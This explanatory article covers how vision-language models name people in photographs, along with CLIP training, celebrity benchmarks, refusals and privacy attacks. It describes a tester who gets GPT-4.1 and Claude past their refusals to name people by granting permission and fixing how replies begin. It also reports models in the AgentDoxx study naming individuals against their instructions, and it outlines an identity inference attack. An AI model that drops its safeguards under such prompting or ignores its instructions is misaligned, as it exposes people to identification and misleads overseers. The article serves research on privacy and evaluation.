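# Identifying celebrities from photographs with vision-language models: accuracy, privacy and refusal

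## What happens when a model is asked who is in a photograph?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that accept pictures run on these models. If someone uploads a photograph of a politician at a lectern and types "Who is this?", the reply may be a name, a description of a person in a dark suit, or a refusal.

The model cuts the picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers. It feeds those numbers and the typed question into a language model, which writes the reply a fragment of a word at a time. If the model links this face to a name, it learned the link in training, from pictures of the politician that appeared on the web next to the politician's name. The link is stored in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The model does not search a file of known faces for a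 match.

### Describing, matching and naming

Describing a photograph means reporting what any viewer could see, such as a grey-haired woman holding a trophy, and doesn't require knowing who she is. Verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, which doesn't require a name either. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) gives the example of a phone that unlocks by comparing the face in front of it with a reference image of its owner. Identification means saying who an unknown person in a picture is.

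The established tool for verification and identification is a face recognition system, which compares a face with a gallery, a stored collection of labelled faces. According to *LowKey* (2021), a paper on shielding photographs from such systems, the software first finds and aligns the face. A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of similar faces, and the software looks for the nearest embeddings in the gallery.

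*A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) distinguishes verification, a one-to-one comparison, from identification, which compares one face with all N people in a gallery. If the best match scores above a threshold, the system returns that person's identity. Otherwise, it returns "not recognized". This option matters because many of the faces given to a real system belong to people outside the gallery.

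These systems are very good at telling faces apart. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, reports that the best of them wrongly reject fewer than 1% of pairs of photos showing the same person, even when the threshold is strict enough that they accept only one in 10,000 pairs showing different people.

A vision-language model has no gallery of enrolled faces, so nobody can remove a person by deleting a record. It also tends to be worse than a face recognition system at comparing faces. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) tested both kinds of system on matching faces across changes of age, with 20 people to choose from. The internal image representation of a vision-language model reached a recall of 0.54, against 0.81 for ArcFace, a standard face recognition network. A model that can name a film star may therefore still do poorly at judging whether two photographs show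 the same unknown person.

The two technologies are less separate than they seem, though. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, used a single matrix multiplication to convert embeddings from face recognition networks into the format of a general image-and-text model, then compared them with a list of 500 celebrity names. The best network's embeddings led to the right name 63% of the time for people whose pictures were not used to fit the matrix. The list of names was the only gallery, and the general model supplied everything else from associations it had learned from the web.

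### How captions teach a model names

The clearest account of how those associations form comes from the paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that many later systems use to process images. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet along with the text that accompanied them. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included the title of every Wikipedia article above a certain search volume. A rule like that will collect captioned photographs of a great many celebrities, even though nobody set out to build a face database.

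CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. In the version most relevant here, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a sequence of square patches. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24, or 576, patches. The encoder converts each patch into numbers and repeatedly mixes information between patches, so that an eye, a hairline and a jaw can all contribute to one summary. In a full-length shot, the face may cover only a dozen or so patches, whereas a face recognition system would have cropped and enlarged it first.

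Training then proceeds by matching:

1. The training program draws a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions.
2. The two encoders turn every picture and every caption into an embedding of the same length.
3. The program compares every picture with every caption, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations. Only 32,768 of them are real pairs.
4. It adjusts the weights of both encoders so that real pairs move closer together and false pairs move apart.

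This is called contrastive training. Radford and colleagues first tried having the model predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned far more slowly that way. Matching captions to pictures is easier, and it rewards learning names. Suppose a batch contains forty pictures of men in suits at microphones, and one caption mentions Barack Obama. A model that has linked that name to his face can pick the right picture, while one that has only learned "man at microphone" has to guess among forty. Over hundreds of millions of examples, training adjusts the weights to improve the matches, often by linking names to faces.

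### From similarity to a name

To name someone with CLIP, a user supplies the photograph and a list of candidate captions such as "a photo of" followed by each name. The model scores each caption by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. Raw values between pictures and captions tend to sit close together, so the model multiplies them by a scale *s* and passes them through a function called softmax, which turns any set of scores into shares that add up to 100%:

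$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,s \cdot \text{sim}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,s \cdot \text{sim}_j}}$$

CLIP learns the scale during training, and its developers capped it at 100 to keep training stable. The invented example below uses a scale of 100, three candidate names and two photographs, one of a celebrity on the list and one of a stranger.

| Candidate | Celebrity's photo: similarity | Share | Stranger's photo: similarity | Share |
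|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0.31 | about 98% | 0.21 | about 84% |
| Name B | 0.27 | about 2% | 0.19 | about 11% |
| Name C | 0.24 | about 0.1% | 0.18 | about 4% |

For the celebrity, scaling turns Name A's lead of 0.04 over Name B into a lead of 4, and *e* to the power of 4 is about 55, so Name A gets roughly 55 times the share of Name B. The stranger resembles none of the three, and all of the stranger's similarities are lower than the celebrity's lowest. Name A still gets 84%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the percentages for the three names must add up to 100%. The percentages also depend heavily on the scale. At the scale of about 14 that CLIP had when training began, the celebrity's three similarities would give only 52%, 29% and 19%.

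One remedy, borrowed from face recognition, is to reject any photograph whose best raw score falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would work perfectly in the example above, but real scores overlap more, so rejecting strangers also means losing many correct answers. Rubab and colleagues left half of their test celebrities off the list of names and measured how well CLIP could reject them. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of pictures of unlisted people received a name, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of the pictures of listed people. Allowing 10% raised that to 83.7%. With everyone on the list and no threshold, CLIP named 88.7% correctly.

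A chatbot's language model writes one word fragment at a time, each time applying softmax to its whole vocabulary rather than to a list of names, so it can answer "I don't know". It can still be biased towards familiar names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a pilot test of InternVL3.5, an open model, with a prompt that required a name in a fixed format. The 14-billion-parameter version correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each. Given four pictures of the footballer Lionel Messi, it answered Cristiano Ronaldo twice, then Chris Hemsworth, then Aaron Hernandez. These errors are examples of false naming, which means giving a person someone else's name. The Ronaldo answers look like the near misses one would expect from similarity in an embedding space, but the other two are harder to explain.

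### The first celebrity tests

Radford and colleagues tested whether CLIP could recognise people using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With 100 names to choose from, the best model put the right name first 59.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43.3% with 1,000 names and 42.2% with 2,000. Smaller versions of the model did somewhat worse.

CLIP's developers judged its accuracy at naming celebrities uncompetitive with commercial products such as Google's celebrity recognition service, and thought it would have little appeal for surveillance where purpose-built systems already existed. They were struck that the model had learned the names from general web data, without a dataset made for the task. They expected that models would need fewer and fewer pictures to link a face to a name as they improved, and urged developers to study such behaviour before deployment. They also warned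 that CelebA over-represents lighter-skinned faces, so the scores may not apply to people with darker skin.

A year later, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported a contrasting result in *MERLOT RESERVE*. They trained a model on the frames, sound and automatic subtitles of 20 million YouTube videos, wanting it to learn what people do and what happens next, but not who they are. To check whether it had learned identities, they tested it on 100 samples of each of 120 celebrities, having it choose among the 120 names. It scored 10.7% from the face, 10.8% from the voice, and 9.6% from both together, where guessing would give 0.8%. CLIP scored 86% on the same faces. The video model reliably named only a few extremely famous people, including Oprah Winfrey, Justin Bieber and LeBron James.

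Zellers and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data. News articles often print a celebrity's picture beside their name, and CLIP learned from pairs like that. In a video, the name comes up only when somebody says it, possibly while the camera is on someone else. They concluded that a model can learn a good deal about events without memorising individuals, though they called for more work. They also concluded that releasing their model was probably less of a privacy concern than releasing models trained on captioned web images, because a model unable to pick the right celebrity out of 120 would do even worse with private people.

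The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether it is correct, because the two models differed in training method as well as data. The later test used a smaller CLIP model than the one that scored 59%, so its higher score of 86% must come from easier photographs or better-known faces rather than progress.

### Why fame matters, and how little of it is enough

A model can link a name to a face only if the two appeared together in its training data, and more examples of the pairing improve its accuracy. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 models and five training datasets and found that, for visual concepts in general, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a subject raised accuracy by ten points, raising it by another ten would require 10,000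 pictures.

Rubab and colleagues found that CLIP's ability to name people rises steeply with their exposure on the web. They estimated exposure roughly by counting each person's pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. CLIP named 16% of the people with a single picture there, 39% of those with four to ten, and 87% of those with more than fifty.

So far this suggests that only the very famous need think about it. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, showed that the bar can be much lower. They devised a test they call an identity inference attack, which works out from a model's answers whether pictures of a given person were in its training data. The tester needs the person's name, some photographs, and the ability to put questions to the model:

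1. The tester mixes the real name into a list of 1,000 candidates.
2. For each of up to 30 photographs, the model picks the best-fitting name.
3. The tester takes the name that wins most often across the photographs.
4. The tester repeats this with 21 phrasings of the caption. If the real name wins under even one phrasing, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

The forced choice is useful because a model shown someone it doesn't recognize will still pick a name, but it is unlikely to pick the correct one consistently.

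Hintersdorf and colleagues first tested the attack on models trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned web images. They used 144 actors who appeared in the collection fewer than 300 times and eight who were not in it. The attack correctly flagged more than 69% of the actors in the data and wrongly flagged none of the others. It still flagged about 60% of people when they had only 25 to 50 pictures in the collection.

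A test on eight absent people is weak evidence for a false-alarm rate of zero. The team had trouble finding more because all 507 of the mostly English-language actors they checked were in the collection, so they ran a controlled version of the test. They added known numbers of captioned pictures of 100 people to a smaller dataset of 2.8 million images, left out another 100 people, and trained 18 models from scratch. With 75 pictures per person, the attack detected over 95% of the people included and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of those excluded. It detected two in three people with ten pictures each, and about one in four with a single picture.

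That last figure comes from a small dataset, where each picture makes up a larger share, and the model chose from a list that always contained the right name, which is easier than answering an open question as a chatbot does. Still, the experiment fits Radford and colleagues' prediction that the number of pictures needed would be small and falling. Hintersdorf and colleagues see the attack as a threat, but also think it could help a person show that a company had trained on their photographs without consent. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) follows up with a defence that makes a model unlearn the link between a name and a face.

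### From the image to the written name

CLIP can only rank captions it is given. To build a model that can produce a name without being given captions, developers attach an image encoder to a language model. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design, called LLaVA. The encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a projection layer converts these into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. The language model then receives the picture tokens followed by the question tokens, and passes them all through a stack of layers before it writes anything.

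Cohen and colleagues tested where in that stack the model identifies who is in a picture. They ran a LLaVA model on one picture, copied its internal state for the picture tokens at a chosen layer, and pasted that state into a second run with a different picture. If the answer switched to the pasted subject, the identity had not yet reached the part of the model that writes the answer. Up to layer 14, the answer switched every time. For example, a run on a photograph of LeBron James answered with the Spotify logo if they pasted in the logo's state at that point. Around layer 20, the original subject became the more likely answer, and pasting after layer 25 changed nothing. In two related models, this crossover came at layers 17 and 24. All three crossovers came after the halfway point, layer 16.

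A second experiment tested whether the model needs all that processing. The team froze the picture tokens at an early layer, so that later layers could read them but not refine them. With the tokens frozen as they arrived from the image encoder, one of the related models still named almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, and the other named more than 30%. The encoder had already done most of the processing needed to identify those subjects, while the rest required further processing in the language model's own layers.

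Models can be less accurate when answering questions about a person in a photograph than about a person named in the text, even when they can identify the person. Cohen and colleagues compared "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" with the same question about the subject of a photograph, using only people and things that each model could already identify. The LLaVA model answered 45.3% of the text questions correctly and 27.6% of the picture questions. A frequent mistake was to name the person in the picture instead of the spouse. Cohen and colleagues suspected that the model identifies the subject so late that too few layers remain to look up anything else. However, the gap was no smaller for subjects that the models recognised early, which does not fit that explanation well.

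Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 models and found that 11 were less accurate with pictures than the corresponding text-only model was with names. Older LLaVA models lost more than a third of their accuracy, while GPT-4o dropped from 77% to 73%. Google's Gemma 3 models lost no accuracy, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model did slightly better with pictures.

Their explanation is that language models look up facts about a subject in their early layers, at the position of the subject's name, so a model that recognises a picture only in later layers misses that stage. In tests with pictures of everyday objects and animals, the models with little or no gap formed a recognisable representation early, and the LLaVA models did not. When the team copied the missing early signals from the text-only model, the LLaVA models recovered on average 35% of the accuracy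 they had lost. Copying the signals into random positions recovered 16%, so part of the recovery did not depend on using the right position.

Asking a model to reason step by step also helped, raising one small Qwen model's score from 28% to 43%. A likely reason is that the model first writes down the person's name, which turns the rest into an ordinary text question.

Newer models reason at length before they answer, and their main difficulty has shifted to identifying the subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on questions about people, places and works shown in pictures. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else. When given the right name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, which excluded every picture that a model failed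 to recognise.

### Names without faces

In the process described so far, the name need not come from the face. A context clue is anything else in a picture that points to a person, such as a caption, uniform, place or companion. People constantly rely on such clues. *Contextual Face Recognition with a Nested-Hierarchical Nonparametric Identity Model* (2018) notes that being at home, at work or at the gym tells us a good deal about whom to expect there. Software could use context clues before chatbots existed. The system in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016) learned from tagged photographs of each person and used the head, the body and the scene. In one setting, its accuracy stayed near 80% even when a black or white patch covered the part that should have identified the person.

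Vision-language models use the same method with far more background knowledge. A number on a football shirt, a club badge and a stadium may together leave only one possible player. Min and colleagues measured how much a distinctive visual detail helps by taking reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, inserting one such detail just before the first wrong guess, and letting the model continue. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture in the same place added only 2.1 points. Inserting the detail after the model had already written a wrong name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

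This result partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers kept only strong clues, from which another language model could name the subject without seeing the picture. Their subjects also included landmarks and paintings. Still, the comparison with plain description suggests that describing the scene at greater length does little to help a model name the subject.

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced celebrities' faces with synthetic ones in famous photographs, then asked models who was in the picture. In an edited photograph of John F. Kennedy, the model rejected the new face when shown it alone, but identified the whole scene as Kennedy and judged the photograph authentic. Across the edited set, Kimi-K3 still named the original celebrity in 62.1% of its responses, and the highest rate for any model was 72.7%. The original photographs had probably appeared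 many times in the models' training data, so the compositions were familiar. The rates would surely be lower for holiday snapshots, which lack that familiarity.

A model may correctly name a basketball player in uniform with little help from the face, which complicates any test of whether it recognises faces. Facts about a person may also come from other clues. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) notes that a model could infer LeBron James's occupation from his jersey. The paper therefore checked celebrities separately from buildings and artworks, and found that the distinction made little difference to its conclusions. A test of face recognition alone has to crop out the rest of the image, but few everyday photographs are cropped that way.

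With web search, a chatbot can use context clues to identify people who were never in its training data. It can read a name badge, a shop sign or a race number, turn it into a query, and find the person in the results. Identification by search already works with text alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers took online profiles of people whose identities were already known, had a language model remove names and other direct identifiers, and gave the remaining description to an AI agent with web search. The agents were able to identify people from these descriptions by searching and cross-checking sources, without using faces. A photograph full of readable detail can serve as the same kind of description. Fame then matters much less, because the person only has to be findable online.

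### Having a name and giving it

A model's reply doesn't reliably show what information it has stored or found. A model may have a strong association between a face and a name but still write "I can't identify people from their appearance" because its developer trained it to. That training changes what the model writes and doesn't necessarily erase the association. A model that can't match the face to a name could give the same reply.

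*AgentDoxx* (2026) examines this difference using anonymised text transcripts instead of photographs. The study instructed 12 models not to identify the person behind each of 143 transcripts, and recorded each model's answers and web search results. GPT-4.1 Mini with search declined to name the person in only eight cases. In one of those, the person's real name had appeared in its search results, and the model left it out of its answer.

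In the other 135 answers, the model named a specific individual, against its instructions, although the right name had come up in its searches for only 29% of the transcripts. Without a search tool, it offered a name 122 times out of 143. Some of those names may have come from memory or inference, and the count includes wrong ones. Someone reading only the final answers could not have told whether a name was retrieved or guessed, or distinguished the one case in which the model deliberately withheld the name from the seven in which its search had not found the person.

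## How often do models name famous people correctly?

A model may refuse to name a film star it could identify, so a single percentage can't show how well it names people. Suppose that, given 100 photographs of celebrities, a model refuses 30 times, gives the right name 63 times and gives a wrong name 7 times. Its overall accuracy is 63%. Its accuracy when answered, the share of correct names among those it gave, is 63 out of 70, or 90%.

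A second invented model never refuses, and gets 75 names right and 25 wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 30 | 0 |
| Right name | 63 | 75 |
| Wrong name | 7 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 63% | 75% |
| Accuracy when answered | 90% | 75% |

Model B is more accurate overall, but it gives the wrong name to more than three times as many people as Model A does. A picture editor writing captions would probably prefer Model A. Someone sorting a private collection of film stills might prefer Model B and correct the mistakes by hand.

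### Why the form of the question changes the score

Open questions such as "Who is this?" are closest to ordinary use. The model has to produce the name, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. But the replies are harder to grade, because they may contain a stage name, half a name or a description such as "the former president". *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a study of why models answer questions about pictures wrongly, avoids this problem by asking yes-or-no questions. To pass, a model must say yes to the right name and no to the names of three other celebrities. A model that always says yes fails, and one that answers at random passes one time in 16 on average.

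A multiple-choice question prints the right name beside some wrong ones, which makes grading easy but rewards guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest, its expected score *s* is:

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that recognises 60% of the people and guesses at random among four names for the rest would score about 70%. The share it recognises may be even lower, because a model can often rule out options without recognising anyone. If the photograph shows a young woman and three of the four names belong to men, the model can choose the right name without knowing who she is.

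A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend heavily on the wrong answers offered. In *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), one model scored 88% on questions about a person's age when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the right one.

Accuracy also depends on how many names the model has to choose from, and an open question provides no list to narrow the choice. Rubab and colleagues had CLIP name people from converted face embeddings. When they lengthened the list of candidates from 500 names to 4,000, accuracy with their best face recognition network fell from 61.0% to 49.5%. Some of the extra names were random pairings of first names and surnames, which no real face should match, so 4,000 real celebrities might have lowered accuracy further.

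A verification test doesn't require the model to name anyone, and random guessing scores 50%, so a score of 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

### Multiple-choice tests of celebrity recognition

Early benchmarks for chatbots that accept pictures mostly used multiple choice. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan et al., 2023) tested 20 abilities, including one called celebrity recognition. A typical question shows Prince Harry and gives David Beckham, Prince Harry, Daniel Craig and Tom Hardy as the choices. The category also covers landmarks and well-known objects, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at recognizing faces. The revised 2024 version has 3,217 questions, with at least 125 for each ability.

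To limit credit for guessing, Liu and colleagues asked each question once for every option, rotating the options each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. Random guessing among four options would succeed once in 256 attempts. The stricter rule lowered the score of GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model for pictures, by 10.8 points to 74.3% on the public part of the whole benchmark. OpenFlamingo, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so nearly all of its original score had come from guessing or favouring certain letters.

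GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of all attempts, and 74% of the questions it declined were about celebrity recognition. Asked to choose between Leonardo DiCaprio, Steve Jobs, Jackie Chan and Elon Musk, for example, it replied that it couldn't identify real people. When Liu and colleagues counted every declined question as correct, its total on the hidden test questions rose only from 74.3% to 76.2%. But each ability makes up only about 5% of the benchmark, so a rough calculation suggests that GPT-4V may have refused around a quarter of the celebrity items. Refusals could therefore have greatly lowered its celebrity score while barely changing its total.

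FaceXBench has 5,000 four-option questions about faces, drawn mostly from existing research collections. They cover 14 tasks, from estimating age to detecting fakes. In about 300 questions, the model must identify a celebrity. Narayan and colleagues tested 26 open models and two commercial ones.

Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B tied for the best celebrity score among open models at 68.7%, or about 58% after correcting for guessing. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the same models scored 56.3% and 57.3%, or about 42% and 43% after correction. A tenfold increase in size therefore added around 16 points to the corrected score.

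GPT-4o, a far more capable successor to GPT-4V, scored 28.0% on the same questions, while choosing at random scored 29.0%. Refusals are a likelier explanation than an inability to recognise celebrities, because GPT-4o scored 78.0% on the benchmark's high-resolution face recognition questions, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B at 76.3%. Narayan and colleagues counted every reply that didn't contain one of the options as wrong, and they found that GPT-4o often declined their questions about age, gender and race. Its celebrity score is best read as a measure of how usable its answers were, and is weak evidence of whom it could recognise.

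Counting refusals as errors is defensible, since a refusal doesn't give users the name they want. But the resulting scores are misleading when people use them to rank models by how well they can recognize celebrities. Reporting the number of refusals beside each score would solve most of this problem.

### Open questions about very famous people

Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, asked open-ended questions about 99 photographs of internationally known people, including Beyoncé, Usain Bolt and Mike Pence. They ran the main tests in December 2024 and January 2025 on open models small enough for modest hardware. Three language models judged whether each answer was right, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly.

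With English prompts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 VL with 7 billion parameters, named the person correctly in 92.9% of the 99 pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision reached 84.8%, Pixtral 80.8% and Aria 78.8%. PaliGemma 2 and MiniCPM 2.6 scored lowest, at 27.3% and 24.2%. With so few pictures, chance could move the top score by about five points either way, but it can't explain a gap of nearly 70 points between the highest and lowest scores.

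General ability doesn't explain the differences between models either. MiniCPM had one of the higher averages on a public leaderboard of image benchmarks, and Llama 3.2 Vision had one of the lowest. InternVL 2.5 did worse with 38 billion parameters (48.5%) than with 8 billion (58.6%). The differences probably come from which captioned photographs each developer collected, and perhaps from how it trained the model to respond to questions about people.

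Accuracy also depends on the photographs. Peinl and Tischler repeated the test on a public collection with two pictures each of 211 celebrities. Several models scored 18 to 28 points lower there, possibly because the pictures were only 256 pixels wide. PaliGemma 2 scored 35 points higher, which could mean it had seen the collection in training. A result of "85% on celebrities" is hard to interpret without the list of celebrities and the source of the pictures. All these models did far worse on people known mainly in Germany.

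### A harder test, and what its totals leave out

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader test of naming, with 3,500 open questions about what a picture shows. The questions fall into nine categories, and 500 of them are in "Notable People & Public Figures". The pictures contain no captions or watermarks that a model could read. The team discarded pictures that closely matched ones in large public training collections and replaced them with images from video.

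The benchmark scores models on identifying people, but its headline totals average only the other eight categories. The team left people out because the commercial models refused so many of those questions that including them would have penalised the models for their developers' policies. Gemini 3 Pro's leading accuracy of 47.4% therefore covers categories such as birds, buildings, logos and vehicles, and does not measure how often it names celebrities correctly.

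For people, the results table has a dash against all ten commercial models and a score for each of six open ones. The scores are F-scores, which combine overall accuracy *A* with accuracy when answered *C*. The published figures fit this formula:

$$F = \frac{2AC}{A+C}$$

The F-score is 74% for Model A and 75% for Model B, the two invented models at the start, although one makes 7 false namings and the other 25. An F-score helps prevent a model from looking good by answering only the easiest questions, but it can't show which kind of failure is more common.

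| Open model | F-score, people | F-score, other eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 7.4 | 12.2 |

The two strongest models did better on people than on everything else, while the other four did worse. The larger Qwen model scored twice as high as the smaller one on people, but a third higher in the other categories. Identifying many moderately famous faces seems to depend heavily on a model's capacity, though six models are too few to be sure.

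These scores are far below the 93% that an older and much smaller Qwen model achieved on Peinl and Tischler's photographs. The main reason is surely the choice of people. Zhou and colleagues included obscure subjects, removed every question that all five of their screening models answered correctly, and then removed some of the remaining easy ones. A model could get an F-score of 13 on the questions that were left and still be able to name nearly every Hollywood star. But if any of the five screening models refused to name people, the first filter would have removed few easy faces, because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer.

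Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* credits the benchmark to the Kimi Team, which also builds the model at the top of the table. Some of the subjects came from the company's internal word lists, and the team used Kimi to search for more. The model's lead of nearly 25 points over the next open model therefore needs an outside check, though none of this shows that the result is wrong. Such a check is difficult because the public release of *WorldVQA* omits the people category for copyright reasons and contains only the other 3,000 questions.

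Zhou and colleagues also measured several models' stated confidence. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was at least 95% in more than 85% of cases, but fewer than half of its answers were right. Even the best calibrated model, Kimi K2.5, was off by 37.9 points on average. These figures cover the whole benchmark, not just faces, but they suggest that asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to catch a wrong name.

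None of these celebrity benchmarks includes a model released in late 2026. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and even WorldVQA has no score for the commercial models on people, so these results don't support a reliable current figure.

### How models compare with face recognition systems

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open vision-language models the same verification tests that researchers use for specialised systems. Each test has 6,000 pairs of cropped faces, and half the pairs show the same person. For each pair, the model had to answer yes or no to the prompt "Are these two images of the same person?"

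Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters was the best model on average. The table compares it with a specialised network trained on a large collection of celebrity photographs.

| Test set | What makes it hard | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | Ordinary variation in web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Cross-Age LFW | Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
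| Cross-Pose LFW | Different head positions | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| AgeDB-30 | Ages 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Celebrities, front and front | Two frontal views | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| Celebrities, front and side | A frontal view and a profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the vision-language model scored 93.3% and the specialised network 99.8%, or about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs of photos compared with about 10. When the photos in a pair were taken 30 years apart, the vision-language model got 66%, not very far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the specialised network's accuracy barely fell.

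Many of the other models did no better than chance. One version of LLaVA scored exactly 50.00% on all six tests, the score a model gets by giving the same answer for every pair. Newer and larger models didn't reliably do better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but the 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.3%. Extra training on faces raised one InternVL model's score from 87.9% to 90.7%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel couldn't include commercial models because of the licences on the test sets, so the comparison doesn't show how far the strongest chatbots lag behind.

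The fame of the people pictured may have inflated even these scores. *VLMs Need Words* tested whether models could tell which of four faces showed the same person as a reference picture. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and the others were invented. The researchers produced the test pictures of both groups with the same image generator and used only East Asian men, so that differences in picture quality, sex or broad appearance wouldn't reveal the answer.

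Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 83.9% of the time for celebrities it could identify and 65.7% for unknown faces. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 77.1% and 41.1%. Guessing would give 25%. A model that can name the person in both pictures only has to match the names, but with strangers it has to compare the faces themselves.

The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the faces, without asking for an answer in words. This raised the larger model's accuracy on unknown faces from 65.7% to 74.1%, so its representations contained some information about faces that was missing from its answers. Both results suggest that a verification score on celebrities will overstate how well a model compares private people.

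### Six models and four pictures

In a small test from July 2025, a programmer building a system to tag and search images first asked three chat apps to name Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 campaign. Gemini named him, but ChatGPT and Claude didn't.

He then sent four images to six models through their APIs and told them to list every notable person from left to right. The images were the Obama photograph, his own profile picture, a photograph of Priscilla Chan and her husband Mark Zuckerberg in Prague, and a poster for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*. The poster shows, from left to right, Vanessa Kirby, Pedro Pascal, Joseph Quinn and Ebon Moss-Bachrach.

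| Model | Obama | The tester | Chan and Zuckerberg | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene | Described him | Declined to name them | Named the film but not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | All four correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | Correct | Nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Jessica Alba, Chris Evans, Ioan Gruffudd, Michael Chabon |
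| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Refused | Sheryl Sandberg, Mark Zuckerberg | Kate Mara, Miles Teller, Michael B. Jordan, Jessica Alba, John Krasinski |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Four characters' names |

The pictures contain seven famous faces. Ignoring the order, Gemini named all seven, Llama and Qwen three each, and Mistral two. GPT-4.1 and Claude named none.

The tester then told GPT-4.1 and Claude that they had permission to name people and specified how their replies should begin. Both now gave all seven names. GPT-4.1 added the robot from the poster, and Claude swapped the last two actors, which the tester did not count as an error because their order in the picture was debatable. Neither model named the tester himself. The two models scored 0% or 100% on the same photographs depending on the instructions, which supports the suspicion that GPT-4o's result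 on FaceXBench reflected refusals.

After trying more pictures that he couldn't publish, the tester roughly estimated that Gemini named public figures correctly more than 90% of the time. He didn't give a count or list the people. The seven published successes are too few to confirm his estimate, because a model that was right only 65% of the time would still name seven faces in a row correctly about once in 20 attempts.

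The pictures also give models clues besides faces. A picture of Obama at a campaign event is about as easy as the task gets, and Chan is easier to name beside Zuckerberg than alone. The poster came out in April 2025, after Gemini's training data ended in January, so Gemini can't have memorised it. But the cast had been public for about a year, so a model that recognised the film could recall the four names and would only have to put them in order. Because the test has one set of published answers per model and only one person who wasn't famous, it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they make them.

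### How a wrong name comes about

Mistral misidentified Chan as Sandberg in the Prague photograph, though the tester saw no resemblance between them. Sandberg was a senior executive at Meta under Zuckerberg and appears with him in many photographs. A likely cause of the error is that captions often name two people without saying which face is whose. A model trained on such captions may associate Sandberg's name with pictures of Zuckerberg and then give that name to the woman next to him. The answer is plausible, so a reader who doesn't know either woman could easily miss the mistake.

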